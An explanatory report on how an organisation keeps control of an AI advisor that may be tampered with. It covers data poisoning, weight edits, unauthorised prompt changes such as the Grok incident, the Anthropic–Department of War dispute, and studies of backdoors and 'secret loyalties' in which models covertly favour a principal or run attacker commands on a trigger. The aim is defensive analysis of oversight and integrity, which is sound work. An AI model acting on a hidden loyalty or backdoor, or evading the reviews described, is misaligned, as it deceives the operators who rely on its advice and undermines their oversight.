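# Control of a compromised AI advisor: what operators can still command, and how they could know

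## What it means to own an AI advisor and to control one

An AI advisor is an AI system that informs or recommends decisions which people then take. It may summarise cables for a diplomat, draft a briefing for a minister or rank bids for a procurement office. Such systems are becoming common in offices. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS on tampering with AI systems, cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. One danger it lists is that a policymaker's briefings could be slanted, week after week, towards an adversary's interests.

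The operator of an AI advisor is the organisation, including its staff, that runs the advisor and relies on its advice. The vendor trained the model and supplies it. The host runs the computers the advisor operates on, and may be the vendor, a cloud company or the operator itself. Normally the operator has formal ownership, which means legal title or a licence, the administrator accounts and the right to switch the system off. Effective control goes further and means that the operator can direct the advisor, tell when it departs from instructions, and correct or replace it in time. A contract can confer ownership, but control depends on facts about the machine, some of which the operator cannot inspect.

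A hypothetical trade ministry licenses a large language model (a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text) from a foreign vendor to use as an advisor. The ministry runs it on rented cloud computers, has connected it to an archive of trade statistics, treaties and old briefings, and holds the licence, the passwords and the off switch. Each week the advisor drafts briefings for the minister and ranks policy options, such as putting a tariff on imported steel, negotiating a quota or doing nothing. Analysts edit the drafts, and the minister decides which policy to adopt.

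### Direction, detection and correction

The ministry can direct its advisor if changing the instructions changes the work to match. When an analyst asks it to include what a steel tariff would cost domestic carmakers, the next draft should include that cost. Direction can fail while other kinds of control remain, and without any tampering. Suppose the vendor has built the model to decline any ranking that involves sanctions, and tells its customers so. The ministry cannot lift the limit, but this is only an inconvenience, because its staff see every refusal and could have a rival model working within days. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the permitted uses of Claude concerned openly stated limits like this one.

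Detection is harder to think about because it can be missing even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the advisor follows every instruction and a second model is ready, but the analysts keep no old drafts and never compare a ranking with the evidence behind it. If somebody altered the advisor tonight to treat one exporting country's steel more leniently, tomorrow's briefing would look much like today's, and the ministry would have no way of knowing that the advisor had stopped obeying it.

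Correction is a matter of time as well as of means. Suppose the advisor generally does as the ministry asks, but on Monday it leaves an option out of a ranking. An analyst notices on Wednesday. The minister must commit on Thursday, and a clean replacement takes ten days to install and connect. Write *d* for the time from departure to discovery, *c* for the time it takes to correct or replace the advisor, and *T* for the time from the departure until the decision becomes costly to undo. The ministry passes if

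*d* + *c* < *T*

and here it fails badly, with two days plus ten against three. The off switch works in a second, of course. But it only takes the bad advice away, and if the analysts who used to write these briefings have since moved to other posts, the ministry arrives at Thursday with nothing in its hands.

The inequality also makes detection especially important. If nobody ever notices the departure, *d* has no upper limit, and no stock of spare models can satisfy the condition. A good record on direction does not help much either. Someone who altered the advisor only on steel would leave it obedient on fisheries, textiles and everything else, so the staff would still feel in command from day to day.

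### The parts of an advisor

The contract names one product. In fact the advisor is a chain of parts, and different people can change different links.

The chain starts with the training data, the text and examples the model learned from. Vendors collect much of it from the public web, so outsiders can plant material there to change what a model learns, which is called data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this requires no access to the vendor. They add that most of the data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so an attacker there usually needs an insider. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before every conversation. The ministry might use its own prompt to require a source for each figure and a ranking by cost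 to households.

Before it answers, the advisor looks up documents in a retrieval store, here the ministry's archive, and it may also draw on a memory of notes kept from earlier conversations. Serving software loads the weights, assembles the prompt and the documents, and returns the answer. Hardware runs all of it. An analyst then sees the draft on a screen, and the program that displays it can shorten the text, reorder the options or hide the sources. The human reader is the last part of the system, because advice does nothing until somebody acts on it, and what reaches the minister can change if the analyst stops checking the drafts.

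The table shows what the ministry's position would normally be. If the ministry ran the model on its own machines, it would take over the host's share.

| Part | Who can normally change it | Would the ministry see the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The vendor and its data suppliers; for public data, anyone who publishes on the web | No. It receives only the finished model |
| Weights | The vendor; administrators at the host | Only by comparing the file with a record of the approved one, which a remotely served model seldom allows |
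| System prompt | The ministry's administrators; the vendor, which may add instructions of its own | Its own text, yes, if someone keeps and reviews the versions. The vendor's additions, usually not |
| Retrieval store and memory | Archive staff; outsiders whose documents flow into the archive; for memory, any user | In principle, since people can read the entries. In practice few reread an archive |
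| Serving software | Engineers at the host and the vendor; makers of the components they use | Rarely |
| Hardware | The host; the manufacturer | Not without attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about which software it has loaded |
| Screen | The ministry's IT staff; the supplier of the program | A new layout, yes. A missing paragraph, probably not |
| Human reader | Managers, through workload and training; anyone able to persuade or pressure the reader | Partly |

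The ministry's formal powers lie mostly in the middle and at the end of the chain, and it sees least of the work done by the vendor and the host. Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoned training data as the main route of attack. They worry less about direct edits to the weights, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each performs, so crude edits leave traces. They are more concerned that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the real one. This advice is sound for a company that builds models, but the ministry has no saved copies from training to compare, so it can't see the traces that would alert a developer. Altering the prompt and the archive, the parts nearest to the ministry, also takes no skill in machine learning. In 2026, outside researchers reached that layer of Lilli, the in-house assistant of the consultancy McKinsey.

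### Integrity, and why no outage reveals its loss

A compromise is an unauthorised or undisclosed change to any part of the advisor that alters what it says or does. Integrity is the absence of such changes. Banerjee and Aarne define it almost the same way, as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", but they apply it mainly to the model, its training data and the systems around them, whereas an operator also has to worry about changes to the screen.

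Both adjectives in the definition are necessary. An intruder who edits the ministry's archive makes an unauthorised change. A vendor may have every right to retune its own model, but if it does so without notice, the ministry is just as unaware of the change. A change that the vendor announces is not a compromise, even if the briefings get worse. Integrity also doesn't guarantee good advice. A model that nobody has altered since the ministry approved it can still misread a treaty or have a bias from its original training, so a bad briefing is at most a reason to look for tampering.

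Security engineers distinguish integrity from availability and secrecy, which they usually call confidentiality. The ministry loses secrecy if a rival government copies its negotiating position, and availability if the cloud service goes down on the morning of the talks. It loses integrity if somebody arranges for the steel quota to come out third in every ranking, whatever the evidence. Of the three, only the outage would be obvious. With the quota ranking fixed, drafts still arrive on time, decently written and with correct figures, and the uptime monitor shows no fault. A quiz on trade law probably wouldn't reveal the change either, and whoever made it has good reason to want the advisor to stay excellent, since people stop reading a poor one.

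Banerjee and Aarne use this distinction to separate two kinds of attack. Sabotage makes a model worse, and they expect performance monitoring and standard ability tests to reveal it fairly easily. Subversion makes the model advance the attacker's interests. They think some subversion is also easy to find, since a uniform political slant shows up when evaluators ask the model enough sensitive questions. Behaviour that only a particular condition triggers can go undetected under the same questions. The ministry's steel problem falls somewhere between these cases, because it is always present when the model is asked about steel, but evaluators may not think to ask about steel.

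They also argue that tampering gets less attention than downtime because an outage immediately costs the vendor revenue and customers, so vendors already spend heavily on reliability. Secrecy has had some attention too, notably in a RAND report on protecting model weights from theft, but they argue that integrity has no comparable framework. This is their judgement of the field, not a measurement. They concede that a tampering scandal would also hurt a company's reputation. But a scandal requires someone to find the tampering, so vendors probably have the least incentive to guard against the best-hidden attacks.

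Tampering is also harder to detect in a learned system than in conventional software, where a developer writes the instructions and a security tool can flag a changed line. Poisoned training data leaves no such line because its effect is in the model's learned behaviour, mixed in with everything else it picked up from training.

### Two precedents from older machines

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million, as Miller (2020) reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* from a classified CIA history. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, GPDel, wrote in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that it had no doubt the history was authentic. More than 120 countries used the company's equipment over the decades. Friendly governments could buy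 sound models. Most others got machines whose output looked random but repeated itself often enough for American codebreakers to exploit, and the agencies required the weaknesses to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests". The buyers owned the machines and could encrypt whatever they liked. Direction failed in the strict sense, since they had paid for secrecy and did not get it, but the operation kept going because detection failed. Correction was possible throughout. In 1982 Argentina became convinced that its equipment had exposed its communications in the Falklands War. Crypto's scientific advisor, whom the agencies had recruited, flew to Buenos Aires, blamed an outdated speech scrambler and declared the main product unbreakable. Argentina, which had no way to settle its suspicion except by asking the vendor, kept buying. The Swiss authorities were better placed, because they could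 inspect the devices they bought or even influence the design, and GPDel assumes that they never received weak ones. A definition of compromise that covered only unauthorised changes would miss this case, because nobody had broken in and the company's owners approved every change.

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where industrial controllers, small computers without screens, ran thousands of fragile centrifuges. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) analyzes the code and identifies two separate attacks. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of ordinary sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the control room's displays looked normal while valves closed and gas pressure rose. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the false readings and its commands no longer had any effect. The later attack, from 2009,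 changed the speed of the rotors. It needed no recording because it suspended the control program, and any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the last value from before. Direction and detection therefore failed together, and correction survived only in a crude form, since staff could replace broken centrifuges quickly but had no reason to suspect the controllers that were breaking them. They could infer little from the breakage because this type of centrifuge often failed in normal use. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, cites officials who put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year. How much damage the software did remains uncertain, and Langner stresses that nobody outside knows how many controllers it reached. He thinks experienced staff could have heard the later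 attack, as whole banks of rotors slowed almost to a stop and sped up again, if they had taken off their protective headsets.

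## Who can change the advisor, and how that power can be limited

Most of the people who could alter the trade ministry's advisor already have the means to do so through a job or a contract. An outsider can try to steal those means. The insiders are in the position of Crypto AG's owners, who only had to approve a design, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to get their code into somebody else's plant.

### People who need not break in

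The vendor has the deepest access, since it decides what the model learns. Within the company, fairly few people can use that power. They include researchers who select training data and engineers who can write to the storage that holds finished weights before release. The vendor's home government may also be able to pressure the company. An intruder who steals a release engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can. In 2020, customers of SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, learned that intruders had entered the company's build system and hidden malicious code in its updates. SolarWinds had signed and shipped those updates itself, so customers who checked the signature found it valid.

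The host's engineers can copy or replace files on the computers they run, and can restart a server with different software. Cloud companies limit this internally, but the ministry mostly has to trust that they do. An intruder would probably target the ministry's own account with the cloud company instead, because its holder can swap the weights or point the advisor at a different archive, and a civil servant is an easier target than a cloud company.

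The ministry's administrators can edit the system prompt, connect and disconnect archives, and create accounts. Thieves get the same access through fake login pages, reused passwords and stolen session tokens. These tokens are small files that keep a browser logged in, so a thief who has one doesn't need the password. Any change the thief makes then appears in the system as an ordinary change by a legitimate user.

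Executives are easy to overlook because many of them have no account that can change the advisor, but they can give orders to someone who has one. A senior official who favours a deal with the steel exporter could tell an administrator to soften the prompt and keep quiet about it. Even if the order were lawful, the advisor would be compromised, because neither the analysts nor the minister would know about the change. An intruder with no login could impersonate an executive, using a convincing message or a cloned voice, and give the same order to a junior administrator who is reluctant to refuse.

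A recruited insider is an employee of any of these organisations who secretly works for somebody else, for money, out of conviction or under threat. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had used his access at work to pass on account details of the kingdom's critics in return for payment. Abouammo leaked information, but an insider with write access could alter a prompt just as quietly. Insiders can also protect an existing compromise, as Crypto's recruited scientific advisor did when he talked the Argentinians out of their suspicion.

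Attackers differ in what they want and how long they can wait. Criminals mostly want money, and they can get it faster by locking the ministry's files than by moving steel down a ranking. A steel company stands to gain from a single decision but may be able to do no more than bribe someone or plant documents. A foreign intelligence service can pay several people for years and leave the advisor alone until an important negotiation. An angry employee already has access but may soon lose it. The vendor might, for instance, want the advisor to favor its other products.

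### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 two American courts considered how much power a vendor keeps over a model after delivering it. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk or perhaps compel its services under the Defense Production Act. On the day of the deadline President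 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and an order to remove Anthropic's products from the Department's systems within 180 days came two days later.

The Department's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

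These claims concern three powers. A vendor can shape a model in training, before the customer has it. It can update the model, which for a language model usually means sending a replacement version. And it may be able to alter or turn off a running copy while the customer depends on it. These powers leave the customer very different amounts of time to respond. A customer can test an update for a month and then reject it, but may have only minutes if someone alters or turns off a running copy during an operation.

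Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector, who said that once the company hands the model to the Department or to a main contractor, it cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The installed copy is static and does not degrade on its own. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the cloud providers and the Department have tested and approved it. A monitoring component gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. On this account, the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on a model already in use.

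The government did not contest any of this. On 17 March Michael had declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration dealt only with the risk in updates. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". They were now worried that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". They offered no evidence that the company could reach a running copy, and the judge, Rita Lin, treated the point as conceded. The government's lawyers also conceded that Claude as a technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left only their distrust of Anthropic.

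Michael's memo also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later traced this to a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call for permission if it needed an exception to one of the restrictions. That would give Anthropic real power over a military decision, but the power would work through a contract and a phone call, and the Department would know every time Anthropic used it.

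On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute Hegseth used, known as Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, not an open refusal to accept a contract term. She noted that the Department decides when to put new models into use and tests each one on the tasks it has in mind. The government produced no evidence that these tests would miss a planted weakness, and it did not claim that its audit of the installed models had found one. Lin also doubted that the government really feared sabotage, because the day after the designation Michael had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling left the Department free to choose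 another vendor.

An operator can largely rely on the finding about the running copy. The testimony came from Anthropic's own staff, but the opposing side controlled the machines, had strong reason to look for a remote switch and did not claim to have found one. The finding on tests is weaker. Lin had to decide whether the government had brought evidence against the tests. It had not, but that does not show that the tests would catch a skilled attempt. She wrote herself that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates undetected.

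Hegseth had also invoked a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, and on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 law's definition does not mention an "adversary" and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise manipulate" it so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training restrictions into it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority thought a bad motive unnecessary because the statute concerns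 what a supplier does to a product's function, not the reason for doing it.

Katsas pointed out that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform. Incidents of this kind look milder in the California order. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. In the dispute over the operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in it, and the company's chief executive then told the Department that he had no objection.

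The two courts seem to disagree on the facts, but they can both be right because they were describing different stages. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means once a copy of the model was installed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas calling the company "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which happens before installation. A vendor that cannot change an installed model can still decide what later models will refuse. Anthropic had announced its restrictions, though, so the Department knew about them and stood to lose only the ability to direct the model.

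Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had read the statute far too broadly, so that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat. In her view, Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that filed a brief for the government, disagrees. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argues that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or condition access to a critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This is correct as a point about control, but it applies to every vendor whose model the customer can't retrain, so it is a better reason to keep a second supplier ready than to single out one company.

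Neither case had ended by late November. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the appeal on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), a lawyer, predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, but he based this on a small sample, the three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. In California, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

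The Department's arrangement with Anthropic is also unusually favourable to the customer. Many organisations use a model that the vendor runs on its own computers, and their position is much weaker.

| Power | Claude on the Department's systems | A model on the vendor's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping the model in training | Anthropic | The vendor |
| Changing it by update | Anthropic supplies a new model; the Department tests it and decides | The vendor, often without asking |
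| Reaching into a running copy | Not Anthropic, on undisputed evidence | The vendor, at any time |

The trade ministry runs its licensed model on rented computers, so its situation is closer to the Department's. The cloud company can still access the running copy, and the ministry should ask the company the questions that the Department eventually asked Anthropic.

### A prompt change at xAI

Changing the instructions given to a model is much easier than retraining it. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said on X the next day that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who made this one bypassed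 it.

The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It would also add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour team to monitor for incidents that its automated systems missed. The incident was the second of its kind in three months. In February a cofounder, Igor Babuschkin, had blamed an employee for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and said the employee had made the change without asking anyone.

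All of this is xAI's own account. In its May statement, xAI did not name the person or explain how the review had failed, so outsiders can't tell whether a junior engineer found a gap or someone senior had the right to skip the process. Each would need a different remedy. Users noticed within hours, but only because the answers were so far off the subject. Publishing the prompt would help against subtler changes, provided the published text is the text Grok actually receives.

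### One prompt change, step by step

Suppose an official at the trade ministry proposes adding a line to the system prompt that tells the advisor to use the exporting country's steel statistics whenever the ministry's own are more than a year old. This would give the exporting country influence over the evidence behind every steel ranking, even though the change looks like routine maintenance and may be intended as nothing more.

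Separation of duties means that nobody can write this line and put it into use alone. The official writes it, other people approve it, an administrator installs it and a different unit keeps the records. Collusion defeats this, and so does a thief who holds several people's logins. It probably fails more often because one colleague has taken over all the roles while most of the team is on leave, for example in August.

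The proposal goes into version control, a system that keeps every past text of the prompt with its author, date and reason, and shows what changed, so reviewers don't have to reread four pages to find one added line. But version control only covers changes that people make through it. If the advisor reads its prompt from a database that others can write to, as McKinsey's Lilli did, someone can change it there without any reviewer seeing a proposal. The ministry therefore needs a program that regularly compares the running prompt with the approved one and raises an alarm if they differ.

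Two people must now approve the line, and the software should refuse to install it until they have, because a busy administrator will sooner or later skip a rule that exists only on paper. One approver should come from the steel desk, where people know whose production figures tend to flatter. They run the old and the new prompt on the same past questions and compare the rankings. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker controls the first approver, and *q* the chance that the attacker then controls the second one as well. The line gets through with probability

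*p* × *q*

If *p* is 2% and the second approver is fully independent, *q* is also 2%, and the attacker succeeds 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 attempts. If both approvers report to the same boss, or both fall for the same fake login page, *q* might be 50%, and the attacker succeeds once in 100 attempts. These figures are invented, but they show why a second approver adds little protection unless the two are independent.

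The approvers then sign the new prompt. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The serving software checks the signature and refuses to load an unsigned prompt. The secret key should stay inside a hardware device that produces signatures but never releases the key, and that works only when both approvers are present. The administrator who installs prompts should have no access to the device. Anyone who steals the key can sign prompts without approval. In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge logins and read the email of American officials, including the commerce secretary. A US government review board reported a year later that Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key. An administrator who can rewrite the serving software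 can get around the signature requirement more easily, by removing the check.

The signed prompt goes first to a test copy, then to one desk for a week and then to everyone, while the old version stays ready. The ministry can treat the vendor's new models in the same way, as the Department of War did with Claude, and install one only after it passes the ministry's own tests. The contract has to keep the old version available, because a right to refuse updates is of little use if the vendor withdraws that version after ninety days. Refusing an update also leaves the old version's flaws in place. A week's trial will not show how the new line in the prompt affects advice on steel if nobody asks about steel that week.

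Every step should leave an entry in a log that administrators cannot edit. Each entry goes immediately to a store that another unit runs and that accepts additions but no deletions. Each entry can also carry a short fingerprint of the one before it, so removing an entry breaks the chain. An administrator could still switch off the sending, so the other unit has to raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. The log does not prevent anything by itself, but it can shorten *d*, the time from departure to discovery, if somebody reads it. Even then, an entry under a stolen login looks normal until the login's real owner sees it.

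The advisor's access should be limited too, under the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its work requires. To draft briefings, the advisor has to read the archive and write to one folder, but it doesn't have to edit its own prompt, delete logs or send email. If somebody hides instructions in an archived document and the advisor follows them, the direct damage is limited to a bad draft. Such limits tend to loosen over time, because staff will ask for conveniences like letting the advisor file its own briefings. They also don't prevent slanted advice, because the ministry has to let the advisor give advice.

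Any approval scheme like this needs an exception for emergencies. If a faulty prompt garbles every currency figure just before a negotiation, nobody will wait for two approvers. The usual solution is an emergency account that skips the approvals and alerts several people when opened. Changes made through it expire after a day unless the normal approvers confirm them. An attacker who knows about the account will try to cause an emergency to get it opened.

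Executives with override rights are the hardest to limit. A minister can tell the approvers to sign a change and the administrator to install it, and few civil servants would refuse. The ministry could give one of the two signing roles to an office that does not answer to the minister, such as the national auditor. The minister might still get the change made, but the auditor would know about it and could tell the people who rely on the briefings. If the minister also controls the auditor, no arrangement of accounts and keys will help.

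### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of these precautions will become legal duties for high-risk AI systems, which include certain uses in hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December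 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The trade ministry's advisor would probably fall outside both articles, because ranking tariff options is not on the list. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Even where Article 15 applies, its tampering clause concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and a vendor that quietly retunes its own model hardly fits that description.

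## Altering the model itself: poisoned training, edited weights and secret loyalties

A reviewer at the trade ministry can read a new line in the system prompt and object to it. An edit to the weights is harder to review because it changes only numbers, and many steps separate those numbers from a recommendation.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each with thousands of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the products, and the total determines how much it contributes to the next layer's input. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next.

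Suppose a draft has got as far as "the ministry should choose a", and only "tariff" and "quota" have any real chance of coming next. Write *a* for the score of "tariff" and *b* for the score of "quota". The probability of "quota" is

1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

With equal scores, the probability of "quota" is 50%. If someone changes the weights so that "quota" scores one point lower, its probability falls to 27%, and at three points lower, to 5%. The model then continues from whatever it has written, so once "tariff" is in the draft, the next sentences will usually give reasons for a tariff, and the analyst gets a fluent argument with no visible errors.

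No single weight holds an instruction such as "rank the quota last". A model has billions of weights, and any one of them may play a part in answers about steel and fisheries and in the choice between "a" and "an". If one weight went from 0.0132 to 0.0147, nobody could tell from the number how the change affected the steel rankings. The ministry could compare the weights with the approved file and see that something had changed, but it couldn't tell from the comparison which advice to distrust.

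### Bias, backdoors and loyalties

A broad bias is a slant that appears whenever its subject comes up. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met. A secret loyalty is a deliberately implanted, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, whom researchers call the principal. "Loyalty" is a figure of speech, since the definition doesn't require the model to feel anything about its principal.

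Banerjee and Aarne point out that broad bias is easier to find than to remove. A developer can rarely trace a slant to particular texts among trillions of tokens, and further training often suppresses the obvious signs while subtler ones persist. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The ministry would soon run into this problem, because an importers' association and a steelworkers' union won't agree on whether a tariff briefing is neutral.

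Secret loyalties differ a good deal among themselves. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, place them on two axes, which the research organisation Forethought summarises in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker has defined to a continuous assessment, in which the model itself judges from the context whether to act. Action space breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever action the model selects in the situation. In the ministry's case, with the steel-exporting country as principal, the corners might look like this:

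| | The action is fixed | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow trigger** | When a question contains a certain tariff code, the advisor leaves the quota out of the ranking | When the file number of the autumn steel talks appears, the advisor argues for whatever would help the exporter in that file |
| **Anything that matters to the exporter** | Whenever the exporter's interests are at stake, even in a question about port fees, the advisor uses the exporter's own statistics | In any conversation the advisor may help the exporter, by softening an adjective, omitting a precedent or suggesting a friendly expert for a hearing |

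The tariff-code example is an ordinary backdoor that happens to benefit someone. The attacker has to know in advance which code will come up, and an analyst who compared the old rankings might work out the pattern. If the advisor instead judges the situation and chooses the action itself, the exporter doesn't have to foresee anything, and the favours can all look different. But the model has to be far more capable, because it must recognise the exporter's interests in unfamiliar business and estimate how much it can do before somebody notices.

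### Poisoning the training data

An outsider who can't access a model's weights may still be able to tamper with the text it learns from. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which gets harder as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

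A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the poisoned share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as high, yet the attack was about equally effective. If attackers had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required 260 million poisoned tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents.

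Gibberish is very different from strategic advice, and a minister would notice it. The team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as clean training continued. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in the study was much smaller than the leading models. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, which may be true, but the evidence covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters.

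The attack's success also depended on the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. The planted behaviour in this case was compliance with harmful requests, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. Fine-tuning data is mostly private, but vendors often gather examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

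Whether text planted on the public web ends up in a training set at all is partly a matter of luck. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for public comment sections. They inserted text into saved copies of web pages, so as not to disturb live sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, the extraction software kept 71.9% of the inserted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

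0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get 250 documents through, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage that.

Their second experiment is closer to the ministry's problem. The planted text favoured one of two rival companies, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus, and needed no trigger. After training on it, models of up to 1.3 billion parameters assigned higher probability to sentences that praised the favoured company. Further training on clean examples of helpful answers removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

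Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned. They then used clean training to turn each model into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. The attack counted as a success if the agent did so at least once in 32 tries. It succeeded in 13% of cases with the smallest model, 52% with the middle one and 93% with the largest. On ordinary tasks without the trigger, the command almost never appeared. A different trigger, a string of rare characters, worked in only about 10% of cases even with the largest model.

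Poisoning 0.1% of the training data took 100 million tokens here, which few outsiders could plant. But the largest model still ran the command some of the time when only 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. That is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used, and the planted behaviour was a harmful action that had survived later training on clean data. This answers one of the main objections to the 2025 study, although only for small models.

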